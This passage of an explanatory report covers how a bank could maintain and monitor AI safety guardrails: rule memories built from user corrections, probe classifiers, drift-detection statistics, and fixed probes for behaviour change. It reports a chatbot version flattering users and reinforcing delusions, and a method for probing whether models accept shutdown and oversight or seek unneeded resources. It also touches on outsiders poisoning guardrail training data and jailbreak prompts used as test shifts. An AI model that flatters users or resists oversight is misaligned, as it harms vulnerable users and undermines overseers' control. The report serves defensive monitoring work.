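Suppose 80 of the 4,000 examples have the wrong label and the guardrail's real accuracy is 95 per cent. It would be wrong on 196 of the 3,920 correctly labelled examples and would appear wrong on 76 of the 80 mislabelled ones. Labelling mistakes would then account for 28 per cent of its apparent errors. If the guardrail faced an unfamiliar threat and judged only half the examples correctly, the share would be 2 per cent. Labelling mistakes therefore matter most for small corrections to a guardrail that already works well, as in the bank's problem with exit charges. Staff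 should check the examples on which the guardrail confidently disagrees with the label.

The novelty search can also miss failures in a category the guardrail learned badly, because similar conversations no longer look new once examples of that category enter the training data. The bank would have to find those failures another way, such as through complaints or regular human review.

Outsiders could also influence the data, since anyone who can send messages can contribute to a cluster. Sangfor has a person confirm each failure, partly to make the process harder to poison. Its test sets come mostly from real traffic, so they are partly independent of the models that generated the training data. On separate test sets based on published research, the final guardrail scored between 92.4 and 97.1 on the three disguises, so it had learned more than patterns specific to Sangfor's own generators.

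### Learning from user corrections

An organisation can also improve a guardrail without changing its weights. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) stores users' corrections as written rules. After each day's use, a larger model turns the reported mistakes into broad rules, such as "Explaining a product's charges is allowed". Where similar cases have opposite labels, the system also writes narrow rules that describe the difference. For each new request, it adds the most relevant rules to the guardrail's prompt.

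LiSA applies a broad rule only after enough cases have supported it. It models the rule's accuracy as a Beta(1 + *s*, 1 + *c*) distribution, where *s* and *c* are the numbers of supporting and contradicting cases, and requires the distribution's 5th percentile to be at least 0.55. With no contradicting cases, the 5th percentile is 0.549 after four supporting cases and 0.607 after five, so the rule takes effect after the fifth.

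Kim and colleagues tested LiSA by simulating five to ten days of use, with 50 or 60 requests a day, on three English-language test sets about privacy and harmful actions by AI agents. F1, averaged over "allow" and "refuse" verdicts, rose from 0.818 to 0.962. A similar memory that held only broad rules reached 0.936. When the team mislabeled a fifth of the corrections, LiSA scored 0.917 with its evidence requirement and 0.854 without it.

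In these simulations, the system received a correction for every mistake it made. Real reports would be far less complete and probably biased. The bank's customers would complain about blocked answers, but someone who received forbidden advice might be happy with it and not report it, so corrections would mostly make the guardrail more permissive. LiSA can require more evidence for permissive rules, but the study did not show that this controls the balance between wrongly blocking answers and wrongly allowing them.

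Local rules also bypass the evidence requirement, and two similar cases with opposite labels are enough to create one. A single mistaken complaint could therefore affect later verdicts, so the bank should have staff confirm corrections before they enter the memory.

### Formal rules that a program can check

Written rules still depend on how a language model interprets them. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with formal rules that a program applies. A language model first converts each action by an AI agent into a record with fixed fields, including the action, the data, the recipient and the authorisation. One rule might block any action that sends confidential data to a recipient outside the organisation.

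After each round of feedback, a language model proposes up to 30 sets of changes. A program rejects any set that contains an invalid rule, or two rules that could apply to the same record and give opposite verdicts. It gives each remaining set two scores, one for how many failures it repairs and one for how much previously correct behaviour it preserves, then picks the set whose lower score is highest. This avoids choosing an update that repairs every failure but breaks behaviour that was correct.

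A new rule stays inactive until the median estimate of its error rate is 5 per cent or less. This takes considerably more evidence than LiSA requires.

| Contradicting cases | Supporting cases needed in LiSA | Supporting cases needed in VEPA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 13 |
| 1 | about 7 | about 32 |
| 2 | about 9 | about 51 |

Even with 13 supporting cases and no contradictions, there is a 5 per cent chance under the same statistical model that a rule is wrong more than 19 per cent of the time. The count can also include the cases that inspired the rule, which makes the estimate optimistic. Nguyen and colleagues suggest counting only later feedback as a stricter alternative, but rules would then take longer to become active.

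The tests used 3,293 recorded agent interactions from three benchmarks, with feedback on half of them. On a mixture of all three, VEPA reached an F1 of 0.86 and LiSA 0.80. VEPA's updates reversed 3.8 per cent of correct decisions, compared with 8.5 per cent for LiSA. The F1 comparison covers only interactions to which VEPA's active rules applied, which probably favours VEPA. By the last round, the rules covered 80 to 89 per cent of interactions in each benchmark. When a language model handled the rest, the combined system still had the highest F1.

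The bank's card policy would suit this design because it largely involves counting digits. The advice policy would benefit less. The record would need a field for whether the reply recommends something, and the language model filling in that field would have to make the same difficult judgement as before. VEPA's guarantee against conflicting rules does not cover mistakes in the record. The record's fields are also fixed, so engineers may have to redesign it before the system can learn a rule about a new kind of risk.

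### Reversing verdicts that are probably wrong

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) adds a small layer that estimates whether a guardrail's verdict departs from the deployer's policy. The layer uses the guardrail's internal state, the long list of numbers from which the guardrail produces its verdict. These numbers can contain information relevant to the bank's policy even if the guardrail never learned to use it. Researchers call small classifiers that read such states "probes", but they are unrelated to the fixed test inputs used to detect behaviour drift.

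One of these two classifiers checks "safe" verdicts, where the only possible error is missing a violation, and the other checks "unsafe" verdicts, where the only possible error is blocking something permitted. The system reverses a verdict if the estimated chance that it is correct falls below one half. Separate classifiers followed the policy more closely than a shared one in all 60 paired comparisons.

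The main tests used three guardrails on two sets of English exchanges, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix.

| Guardrail and test set | Verdicts that match the policy, before and after | Missed violations caught | Permitted content blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, PKU-SafeRLHF | 86.4% → 92.6% | 70.3% | 4.9% → 8.0% |
| WildGuard, PKU-SafeRLHF | 90.6% → 93.2% | 38.3% | 12.0% → 6.7% |
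| Beaver, PKU-SafeRLHF | 78.7% → 92.0% | 80.6% | 1.8% → 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3, WildGuardMix | 92.3% → 94.3% | 34.6% | 4.1% → 2.6% |
| WildGuard, WildGuardMix | 93.2% → 94.5% | 29.1% | 3.8% → 2.6% |
| Beaver, WildGuardMix | 89.8% → 93.3% | 54.6% | 0.5% → 2.8% |

The change that improved Llama Guard 3 on PKU-SafeRLHF would block too many permitted requests at the bank. It would stop another 3.1 per cent of them, or about 31,000 a day, when there are only 1,000 violations to catch. The bank would have to choose a different threshold for reversing "safe" verdicts, using examples that reflect its own traffic.

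Sandoval and Topcu used a language model, GPT-5-Nano, to determine which verdicts matched the policy, and they also trained the classifiers on its labels. When they used human labels instead, agreement improved in four of the six combinations.

The same layer can adapt when traffic changes. After a statistical alarm, staff label 300 recent items, and engineers retrain the small classifiers and test them on a separate set of 300 items. The retrained classifiers pass if recall is no more than five points below its earlier level and the share of permitted content blocked is no more than five points above its earlier level. The team simulated 100 episodes by gradually adding a category of harm that the classifiers had not seen in training. Retraining fixed 79 of them within four attempts, using a median of 600 labels per episode. The other 21 needed fine-tuning of the guardrail itself.

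The word "repaired" overstates the results. Recall on the held-out items improved in only 44 of the 79 cases, and the median change was 1.4 points, so in many episodes the old classifiers may have been nearly good enough already. The drift was also artificial, with one new category added at a time. The method works best when the deployer can read the guardrail's internal state, which usually requires the deployer to run the guardrail. Versions that used only the guardrail's score caught fewer of the missed violations in every comparison.

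### When the guarded model changes

Some guardrails use the internal states of the guarded model instead of running a separate model on the text. This adds little computation because the guarded model already produces those states. However, because the guardrail depends on them, an update to the guarded model can stop the guardrail from working properly, even if the guardrail itself is unchanged.

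Suppose such a guardrail blocks prompts that score 3.0 or more, and an update to the model adds 0.5 to every score. Harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones, but the guardrail now blocks a harmless prompt whose score rose from 2.6 to 3.1. If the update had lowered every score instead, some harmful prompts would have fallen below the threshold.

*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, November 2026) reports how often this happens with public models. Shire and Kim trained small classifiers on the models' internal states, set each threshold for a 1 per cent false-positive rate, and kept both unchanged when they replaced the model with its successor. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. At the bank, that would mean about 151,000 wrong blocks a day instead of 10,000.

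That update replaced a base model, which only continues text, with a version trained to follow instructions. A bank would rarely make such a change in a live service. The four updates between released versions of instruction-following models are closer to the updates it would face. In the table, ranking accuracy is the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

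| Update | False-positive rate multiplied by | Recall, before and after | Ranking accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 97.8% → 97.3% |
| Llama-3 to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2.25 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 98.1% → 98.1% |
| Qwen2 to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.03 | 74.3% → 69.7% | 97.9% → 97.5% |
| Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini | 1.17 | 73.2% → 74.1% | 97.8% → 97.7% |

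Two of the four updates changed the false-positive rate by more than a factor of two, one raising it and the other lowering it. The Mistral update halved recall. It would also reduce complaints about wrong blocks, which the bank might welcome without realising the cause. A test of ranking accuracy alone would have missed both problems. The Llama and Qwen updates also changed the standard text around each prompt, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

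The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons in the main set and at least halved in one. Eight of those ten increases came from the nine comparisons that started with a base model and used raw prompts. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, and only one case lost recall on this scale, so the study can't show how common such losses are in larger commercial models.

The bank can reset the threshold fairly easily by running 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the new model and setting the threshold from their scores, much as in conformal calibration. In the nine comparisons where Shire and Kim report this result, resetting brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target, without new labels. Recall may not return to its old level, though. In the worst case above, it was 39.6 per cent before the update and 35.1 per cent after the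 reset.

A guardrail that reads only text avoids this problem, although it may judge a new model's replies less accurately. If the guardrail uses the model's internal states, the bank should test and release the model, the classifier and the threshold together. It should also roll them back together, since a threshold chosen for the new model could be just as wrong for the old one.

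## Detecting change in traffic and in guardrail scores

The bank knows when it replaces a model, but its customers can start asking different questions at any time. A guardrail that has become less accurate keeps returning scores without any error message.

Comparing the guardrail's verdicts with correct labels would reveal the problem, but those labels arrive late or never. In the earlier example of a million requests a day, including 1,000 violations, a guardrail with 90 per cent recall misses 100 violations a day. If recall falls to 60 per cent, it misses 400. Staff who read 1,000 randomly chosen passed requests a day would find about one missed violation every ten days before the fall and one every two or three days after it. They would need several weeks to be confident that recall had changed.

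A monitor that has to react within hours uses the inputs, their embeddings and the guardrail's scores. A few human labels still help with slower checks. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes monitoring software that estimates the error rate for a batch of traffic, such as one week's, by combining a few human labels with many from a cheaper source, such as another model. The software raises an alarm when the lower bound on that estimate exceeds a fixed limit. This method needs enough human labels in every batch, so it suits weekly checks better than hourly ones.

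### Why repeated tests cause false alarms

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, defines an alarm as a stopping time:

τ = inf{t ≥ 1 : W_t(Z_1, …, Z_t) > b}

Here Z_t is the score of interaction *t*, W_t is a statistic computed from all the scores so far, and b is the alarm threshold. The alarm time τ is the first *t* at which W_t exceeds b. It is a "stopping time" because the decision to stop at any moment uses only the data available by then. Raising b reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes.

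An ordinary significance test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. If the bank runs one every hour on fresh data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a day is 1 − 0.95^24, or 71 per cent. Over a year, the bank would get about 440 false alarms. Farran (2026) points out in *When Your Model Stops Working* that any such test, repeated indefinitely, will eventually raise a false alarm even when the model is stable. Li's rolling test on an AI judge's scores also looked better at finding real changes than it was, because 16 of its 60 "detections" came before the change.

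Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five detectors daily for 30 simulated days on census records whose distribution never changed. One was the population stability index, a common measure in credit scoring that compares the shares of records in each bin. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on fewer than two days with 200. With ten bins and 50 records, chance alone gives an average index of about 0.18, close to the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

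The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, by contrast, raised alarms on an average of less than half a day in 30. By the arithmetic above, even one 5 per cent test a day should give about 1.5 false alarms over that period. The software may have been correcting for multiple tests all along, because Singh's tables show identical counts with and without a correction. The result is therefore weak evidence that a bank can safely repeat an uncorrected test.

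Change is also harder to detect in live traffic because requests depend on one another. If the guardrail blocks a customer's question, the customer may rephrase it five times, and those five scores carry less information than scores from five different customers. The bank could reduce this problem by using one score per conversation.

### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance

This detector compares recent guardrail scores with a fixed set of reference scores from a period when the system was working well. For every possible score x, it calculates the share of each set at or below x, and takes the largest gap:

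D = max over x of |F_recent(x) − F_reference(x)|

Suppose the two sets contain five scores each:

- **Reference:** 0.02, 0.04, 0.07, 0.10, 0.35
- **Recent:** 0.05, 0.12, 0.20, 0.40, 0.55

At x = 0.10, the shares are four-fifths of the reference scores and one-fifth of the recent ones, a gap of 0.6. No other value of x gives a larger gap, so D is 0.6. With so few scores, a gap this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time. With 100 scores in each set, a gap of only about 0.19 would be significant in a single test at the 5 per cent level.

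That cut-off is valid for one test on independent scores. A monitor that recalculates D after every request needs a higher cut-off, which the bank can find by replaying unchanged traffic and recording the largest D in each replay. Leong used 50 replays and set the threshold at the 97th percentile of their maxima. In one of Leong's tests, with 100 scores in each set, the threshold was 0.292. An estimate from 50 replays is rough because the two highest maxima largely determine it. Sandoval and Topcu used 4,000 replays for their alarms. Both methods control false alarms only over a period as long as each replay, and only if future traffic resembles the replayed traffic.

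### Maximum mean discrepancy

A change in what customers send may leave the scores where they were. If customers started writing in Welsh, for example, the guardrail might give their messages the same low scores as before, whether or not it understood them. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares embeddings instead. It measures the similarity of two embeddings x and y with a function such as

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

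which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The width σ determines how quickly it falls. The detector then calculates

MMD² = average k within recent + average k within reference − 2 × average k between the two

If the averages are 0.50 within the recent set, 0.48 within the reference set and 0.40 between them, MMD² is 0.18. If both sets came from the same distribution, the result would be close to zero.

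To set the threshold, the bank can pool the reference embeddings, split them at random 1,000 times and see how large MMD² becomes by chance. This is valid if the items are interchangeable when nothing has changed, and if the bank chooses σ before it sees the new data. The threshold controls the false-alarm rate for a single test only, so an hourly check still needs a correction for repeated testing.

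In Leong's tests on safety classifiers, MMD detected the change in all 120 streams as soon as it had a full window of new items. It also raised false alarms in up to 10 per cent of unchanged windows, depending on the classifier. Singh, however, found that MMD with default settings detected almost none of the changes to a single feature, people's age, even when it shifted by 20 years. The bank should therefore introduce some known changes to test whether MMD, with the chosen σ, can detect the kind the bank cares about.

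### A betting test

A betting test allows the bank to look at the result after every request without using up its false-alarm allowance. It starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets that scores are now higher than the reference average μ₀:

W_t = W_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t × (score_t − μ₀))

The test sets the size of the bet, λ_t, before the next score arrives. If μ₀ is 0.10 and λ is 2, a score of 0.30 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a score of 0.05 multiplies it by 0.9. The alarm goes off when wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5 per cent false-alarm limit. Nine consecutive scores of 0.30 would reach that threshold.

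If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and expected wealth stays at 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of wealth ever reaching 1/α is at most α, however long the test runs. This requires that scores are bounded, that bets are small enough to keep wealth from becoming negative, and that the expected value of each score, given everything before it, equals μ₀. A second test with bets in the opposite direction can check for falling scores.

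The last condition is difficult to meet because the bank only has an estimate of μ₀. In Leong's simulations of 500 unchanged scores, the test raised false alarms in at most 0.8 per cent of streams when it used the true average, and in up to 4.5 per cent when it used an estimate from 500 scores. The bank receives 500 requests in less than a minute. Over weeks, even a small error in the estimate or an ordinary difference between daytime and evening traffic could accumulate into an alarm.

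*When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) shows that the guarantee can fail badly in practice. On real streams of forecasts, a related family of sequential detectors raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested. The paper recommends reporting the number of alarms on clean data alongside any claim of this kind.

A betting test is not necessarily faster, either. In an early comparison on a gradual change, Leong's betting test detected the change in all 10 streams and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector in only 4, but the betting test had used 500 reference scores and the other detector 100. When both used 500, both detected the change in all 10 streams, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector took 71.5 steps on average, compared with 122.6 for the betting test. Collecting a larger reference set may therefore help the bank more than choosing a more sophisticated test.

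### Four safety classifiers and five kinds of shift

Leong's main experiment applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector to the scores of four safety classifiers. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, with each prompt counted as one step. Four classifiers, five kinds of shift, two window sizes and 20 random repeats gave 800 runs.

A run counted as a success only if the alarm came after the change and a matching unchanged stream stayed quiet. By this standard, the detector succeeded in 86.8 per cent of runs. Every changed stream eventually set off an alarm, so all 106 failures were due to false alarms, either before the change or on the unchanged stream. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 steps. The table averages results across both window sizes.

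| Kind of shift | DeBERTa | Text-Moderation | Llama Guard 3 | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts | 28.4 | 34.6 | 69.6 | 85.6 |
| Singlish | 32.2 | 33.2 | 93.9 | 83.3 |
| Long harmless text | 24.5 | 29.6 | 47.2 | 43.9 |
| Public jailbreaks | 23.5 | 24.8 | 42.4 | 27.6 |
| Attack strings | 36.5 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 27.7 |

The row for long harmless text was meant to test harmful passages hidden in long documents, but the software kept only the first 1,000 characters. In two-thirds of the examples, the classifiers therefore received only the harmless text around the passage. The table still shows that the delay measured on one guardrail is a poor predictor of the delay on another. Detecting Singlish prompts took more than three times as long as detecting attack strings with Llama Guard's scores, but slightly less time with DeBERTa's.

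False alarms occurred on 2.0 to 9.5 per cent of the unchanged streams, depending on the classifier. A million requests contain 2,000 streams of that length, so even the lowest rate would give the bank about 40 false alarms a day. The bank would need to set its thresholds using much longer replays, or monitor a small sample of its traffic.

The study's main limitation is that it tested detection of a constructed change in scores, not detection of a loss of accuracy. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so even a guardrail that worked perfectly would have set off the alarm by giving the harmful prompts high scores. Conversely, an attack that fools the guardrail can fail to set off the alarm, because it produces the same low scores as ordinary traffic.

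The change was also far larger than most that a bank would see. In a simulation with DeBERTa-like scores, the detector found the change in four out of five streams only when at least 20 per cent of traffic was of the new kind. CUSUM, a method that adds up small excesses over the expected value, needed only 4 per cent but took about 930 steps. At the bank, 4 per cent would be 40,000 requests a day, or 40 times the usual number of violations, so violations could double or triple without either method detecting the change.

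Leong also tested DeBERTa on a mixture of harmless prompts that included code, creative writing and longer conversations. With a threshold set on more uniform prompts, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3 to 23.4 per cent. Resetting the threshold on a sample of the mixture lowered the rate to 2.6 per cent. The bank's reference should therefore include traffic from weekends, paydays and the end of the tax year, or these will look like drift.

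**Automatic correction.** After an alarm, Leong's system tried to adapt without new labels. It used a layer that returns a set of possible labels for each item and abstains unless the set contains exactly one. The set was meant to include the correct label 90 per cent of the time. A small model learned to distinguish old embeddings from new ones, and the system gave more weight to old examples that resembled the new traffic.

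For three of the four classifiers, the small model separated old examples from new traffic perfectly. Because no old example resembled the new traffic, all of them received the same minimum weight, and the correction had almost no effect. On reworded prompts, the share of Llama Guard's sets that included the correct label fell from 89 to 17.5 per cent, and the correction raised it to only 19 per cent. On the same kind of shift, the correction raised DeBERTa's share from 39.5 to 78.5 per cent.

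Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers before the comparison raised Llama Guard's figure on public jailbreaks from 55.5 to 88.5 per cent. Leong did not measure the recovery on other shifts or count how often the system abstained, so some of the improvement could depend on sending many more items to staff. The bank can at least check for the failure by recording the weights, because identical weights mean no correction has taken place.

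### Watching the groups where harm occurs

A change in a small part of the traffic barely affects overall statistics. If 2 per cent of the assistant's drafts concern pensions and their average advice score rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the average over all drafts rises by only 0.004, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance grows by at most 0.02. A separate monitor for pension drafts would detect the change easily.

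*DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on toxic comments. Its system monitors five things: overall wording, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, the toxicity it predicts, and the share of all comments that are toxic but missed. On later comments from the Civil Comments dataset, the wording measure was 0.08, far below its alarm threshold of 0.30. But the share of comments with identity attacks had risen by 3.3 percentage points and the share of missed toxic comments by 1.2 points, and both increases set off alarms.

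The threshold for overall wording may have been too high. The measure reached 0.28 when the team switched to DynaHate, a dataset of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers, but this did not trigger an alarm. The more useful monitors also relied on human labels. In a live service, the bank would have to replace those labels with delayed reviews or weaker signals, such as whether a draft names a fund. Because any one monitor can trigger an update, false alarms add up. Seven independent measures, each with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, would have a combined rate of about 30 per cent.

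After an alarm, DriftGuard retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples. It aims for a mix of 35 per cent toxic comments the classifier is likely to miss, 25 per cent identity-related ones it is likely to miss, 25 per cent harmless comments it is likely to flag, and 15 per cent comments it is uncertain about. Xin and colleagues compared this selection with 800 random examples, balanced between toxic and harmless.

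| Retraining examples | Recall, Civil Comments | Missed toxic, share of all comments | Recall, DynaHate | Missed toxic, share of all comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 7.7% | 71.1% | 15.9% |
| Random, balanced | 85.0% | 5.0% | 81.7% | 7.9% |
| Selected | 87.8% | 6.1% | 85.2% | 8.1% |

The comparison with random examples is hard to trust because the selected examples gave both higher recall and more missed comments, which is impossible on a single test set. The figures imply that 50 per cent of the Civil Comments test items were toxic in the first and third rows but only 33 per cent in the second, although the paper describes one test set for all three.

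Recall was consistently higher with retraining than without it, but the benefit varied. On Civil Comments, recall rose while the implied false-positive rate stayed at about 21 per cent. On DynaHate, the false-positive rate rose from about 63 to 71 per cent, so the classifier caught more toxic comments partly by flagging more comments overall. The retrained models also had new decision thresholds, set with labels from the new data, which alone could explain some of the higher recall.

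### Separate references for images, audio and video

If photographs usually score higher than typed messages, an increase in photographs changes the overall scores even though neither kind of content has changed. The bank therefore needs a separate reference for each modality, as with blocking thresholds, and should also track each modality's share of traffic.

The windows will also fill at different speeds. The bank collects 100 scores in about ten seconds from 900,000 typed messages a day, but needs eight hours to collect as many from 300 video clips a day. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) found that larger windows generally improved detection on satellite pictures but took longer to fill and process. One detector worked well even with the smallest window, so the bank should compare several detectors before accepting a long wait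 for video.

There is no direct evidence on how well drift detection works for multimodal guardrails. Four searches of arXiv found no drift-detection experiments on policy guardrails for images or audio, and none on video of any kind. The nearest evidence comes from medical and satellite images, health recordings and detectors of synthetic speech.

**Images.** *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) tested a model for detecting tumours in tissue images. The study compared images from three hospitals that used one type of scanner with images from two hospitals that each used a different type. For both new scanners, MMD was about 25 times its normal level. At one of the two hospitals with new scanners, the model's ranking accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points, but at the other it rose slightly. A new phone camera could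 similarly set off the bank's alarm without affecting the guardrail. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) also found that performance became more variable outside the normal range, but not always worse.

The tumour model's confidence distinguished the two cases better. Its predictions moved towards 50 per cent where accuracy fell and stayed well separated where accuracy held. The bank could combine an embedding alarm with a check for scores clustering around the middle, but high confidence would not prove that the guardrail still works. According to Leong's summary, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated small changes in a safety classifier's input embeddings, and accuracy collapsed while confidence remained high.

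A bank might use a synthetic speech detector to protect its phone line against cloned voices. *Towards Data Drift Monitoring for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Wang, Ge and Yamagishi, 2025) measured how far the output of 12 speech synthesisers lay from older examples. Newer synthesisers tended to be further away, even for a detector that made no errors on any of the 12, so drift did not always mean more errors. Drift was still useful as a guide to retraining. In a larger collection, retraining on eight hours of speech from the newest group of synthesisers cut the error rate on that group from 6.4 to 0.6 per cent, while eight hours from the oldest group cut it only to 4.0 per cent.

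*Unsupervised Data Drift Monitoring for Deployed Deepfake Speech Detectors* (Prokeš, Staněk and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that judges recordings one at a time instead of in windows. It measures each recording's distance from the genuine speech and from the fake speech in the detector's training data, and sends the recording to a person if it is close to both or far from both. One detector accepted 61.7 per cent of the fakes in a realistic test set as genuine, but with the monitor only 0.02 per cent got through without an alert.

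To achieve this, the monitor flagged 79.5 per cent of all recordings in that set, far too many for a bank's staff to review. Two detectors raised alerts on about four-fifths of test recordings even when these came from the same benchmark as their training data. Genuine speech had also moved away from the reference, which Prokeš and colleagues attribute partly to codecs, the methods that compress sound. If the bank's phone supplier changed its codec, every caller's speech could suddenly differ from the reference.

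**Video.** Video traffic can drift for any of the reasons that pictures or sound can, so the bank could monitor each clip's frames and soundtrack separately. Neither monitor would detect a change in the order of events.

To find harmless causes quickly, the bank should store the phone model, app version, codec and language with each score. If an alarm disappears when the bank compares only photographs from the same phone model, the new camera probably caused it. A change in the language mix needs more care, because the guardrail may be less accurate in the new language. Scores can also jump because of a software fault, as when Leong's system recorded empty replies as 1.0. An output guardrail's scores can also move because the guarded model has changed, which the bank would test with fixed probes.

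If none of these explains the alarm, staff should label a few hundred recent items, including some that passed the guardrail, before anyone retrains it or changes a threshold. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* found that in its tests the automatic response to alarms caused the damage, while regular updates that did not depend on an alarm produced the benefit.

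## Detecting change in the model's behaviour

Suppose the bank's assistant declined 2 per cent of requests in February and 3 per cent in March. The model may have become more cautious, or customers may have asked different questions. If an unchanged model declines 40 per cent of investment questions and 1 per cent of everything else, its overall rate rises from about 2 to 3 per cent when investment questions grow from 2.5 to 5 per cent of traffic. A monitor on live scores cannot separate the two causes.

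Using fixed probes keeps changes in what customers send from affecting the comparison. If the settings and conversation history also stay the same, a lasting difference must come from the assistant or from whatever scores its answers. The bank should store both the model's draft and the reply that left the output guardrail, so that it can tell whether a rise in refusals came from the model or from a stricter guardrail.

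### Two comparisons of ChatGPT

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One task was to decide whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0 to 51.1 per cent, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6 to 76.2 per cent.

Half the numbers were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called nearly all of them composite, so it scored about 50 per cent. If the test had used only composite numbers, the model would have looked almost perfect. The bank's probes therefore need to include both questions the assistant should answer and questions it should decline. Otherwise, an assistant that started declining everything would appear to have improved.

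Much of the fall in accuracy came from a change in how GPT-4 followed instructions. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the March version wrote 638 characters on average, while the June version wrote about four, usually just the answer. Without the request for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6 to 51.0 per cent.

These were two separately dated versions, both available through OpenAI's API. Tests at shorter intervals can show roughly when a change happened. *ChatLog* (2023) tested ChatGPT every month and found that its performance changed in steps, with one between March and April and another between June and July. In the first step, its F1 score on a reading test fell from 58.1 to 48.2.

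*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk et al., 2026) found a larger change in behaviour under a single API name, "gpt-5-chat-latest", between mid-August and early October 2025. Another model played a trusting user in 14 conversations of 20 turns each, on subjects such as conspiracy theories and early signs of mania, and a dated version of GPT-5 graded the replies. In August, harmful behaviour such as flattery and reinforcing delusions outweighed helpful behaviour such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help by about ten to one, but by October the balance had reversed.

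ChatGPT-4o's results through the API stayed roughly level, so a change in the test procedure is an unlikely explanation. The size of the reversal is less certain. Each date had only 14 conversations, and after the fixed opening messages the simulated user responded to whatever the model wrote. Two human graders also scored the October conversations, and in their average scores helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by only 2.6 to one.

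According to OpenAI's documentation, this name points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so customers should expect the model behind it to change. The bank should ask for a dated version where the provider offers one. The bank still needs probes, because the provider can change the software and hardware that run a dated model.

The probes also have to go through the same system as customers' messages. ChatGPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the ChatGPT product as through the API. A bank that sent its probes straight to the provider, without its own system prompt and document search, might be testing a very different assistant from the one its customers use.

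Probes that ask a single question can miss changes that appear later in a conversation. In the ChatGPT product, ChatGPT-4o's suggestions of outside help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while ChatGPT-5's increased until near the end of the conversation. Some of the bank's probes should therefore be scripted conversations, such as one in which a customer asks for a recommendation, hears that the assistant can't give one, and asks again.

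### Telling drift from chance

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, points out that studies like these do not state the smallest change they could have detected, and presents a method that does. The method starts with a question designed to reveal one tendency, such as whether the model accepts being shut down. A language model rewrites the question in six ways, and each rewording is a probe. Answers to the six probes tend to change together, so Kaplan counts them as one independent piece of evidence.

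The two main sets have 30 question groups each. One tests self-interest, or whether the model declines resources or access its task does not need, and the other tests whether it accepts oversight. A third set has 35 harmful requests, each worded only one way. A separate model classifies each answer as aligned (acceptable) or not, and drift is the change in the share of aligned answers.

At the bank, one group might contain "I have £5,000 in savings. Should I buy shares?" and five rewordings. If the assistant correctly declines to advise on all six in May but on only four in June, the change for that group is −33 percentage points. Drift is the average change across all groups. Comparing each probe's results with its own earlier results removes variation caused by some questions being harder than others.

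The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change the test would find 80 per cent of the time:

minimum detectable drift = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

The minimum detectable drift is the standard error multiplied by the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change of that size. Suppose the changes in the bank's 30 groups have a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error is then 12/√30, or 2.2 points, so the minimum detectable drift is 6.1 points. Halving that drift would take 120 groups. Kaplan estimates the standard error by resampling whole groups 10,000 times, which keeps the six related answers in each group together.

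A null test then checks whether the method finds no drift when there is none. Each version of the model answers every probe twice, so the true difference between its two samples is zero. On the self-interest questions, the samples typically differed by about 3 points. The 95 per cent interval excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, the number expected by chance.

The null test is still needed when the temperature is set to zero, so that a model always picks its most likely next token. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, found about one distinct wording for every four runs of GPT-4o mini at that setting, though many of the differences may not have affected the meaning. The bank should also run null tests across different days and servers, because Kaplan's readings of one unchanged model varied by up to 3 points between servers.

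The table gives the minimum detectable drift, in percentage points, for one comparison per model and setting. Unlike Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B can reason before answering.

| Model and setting | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen, reasoning off | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

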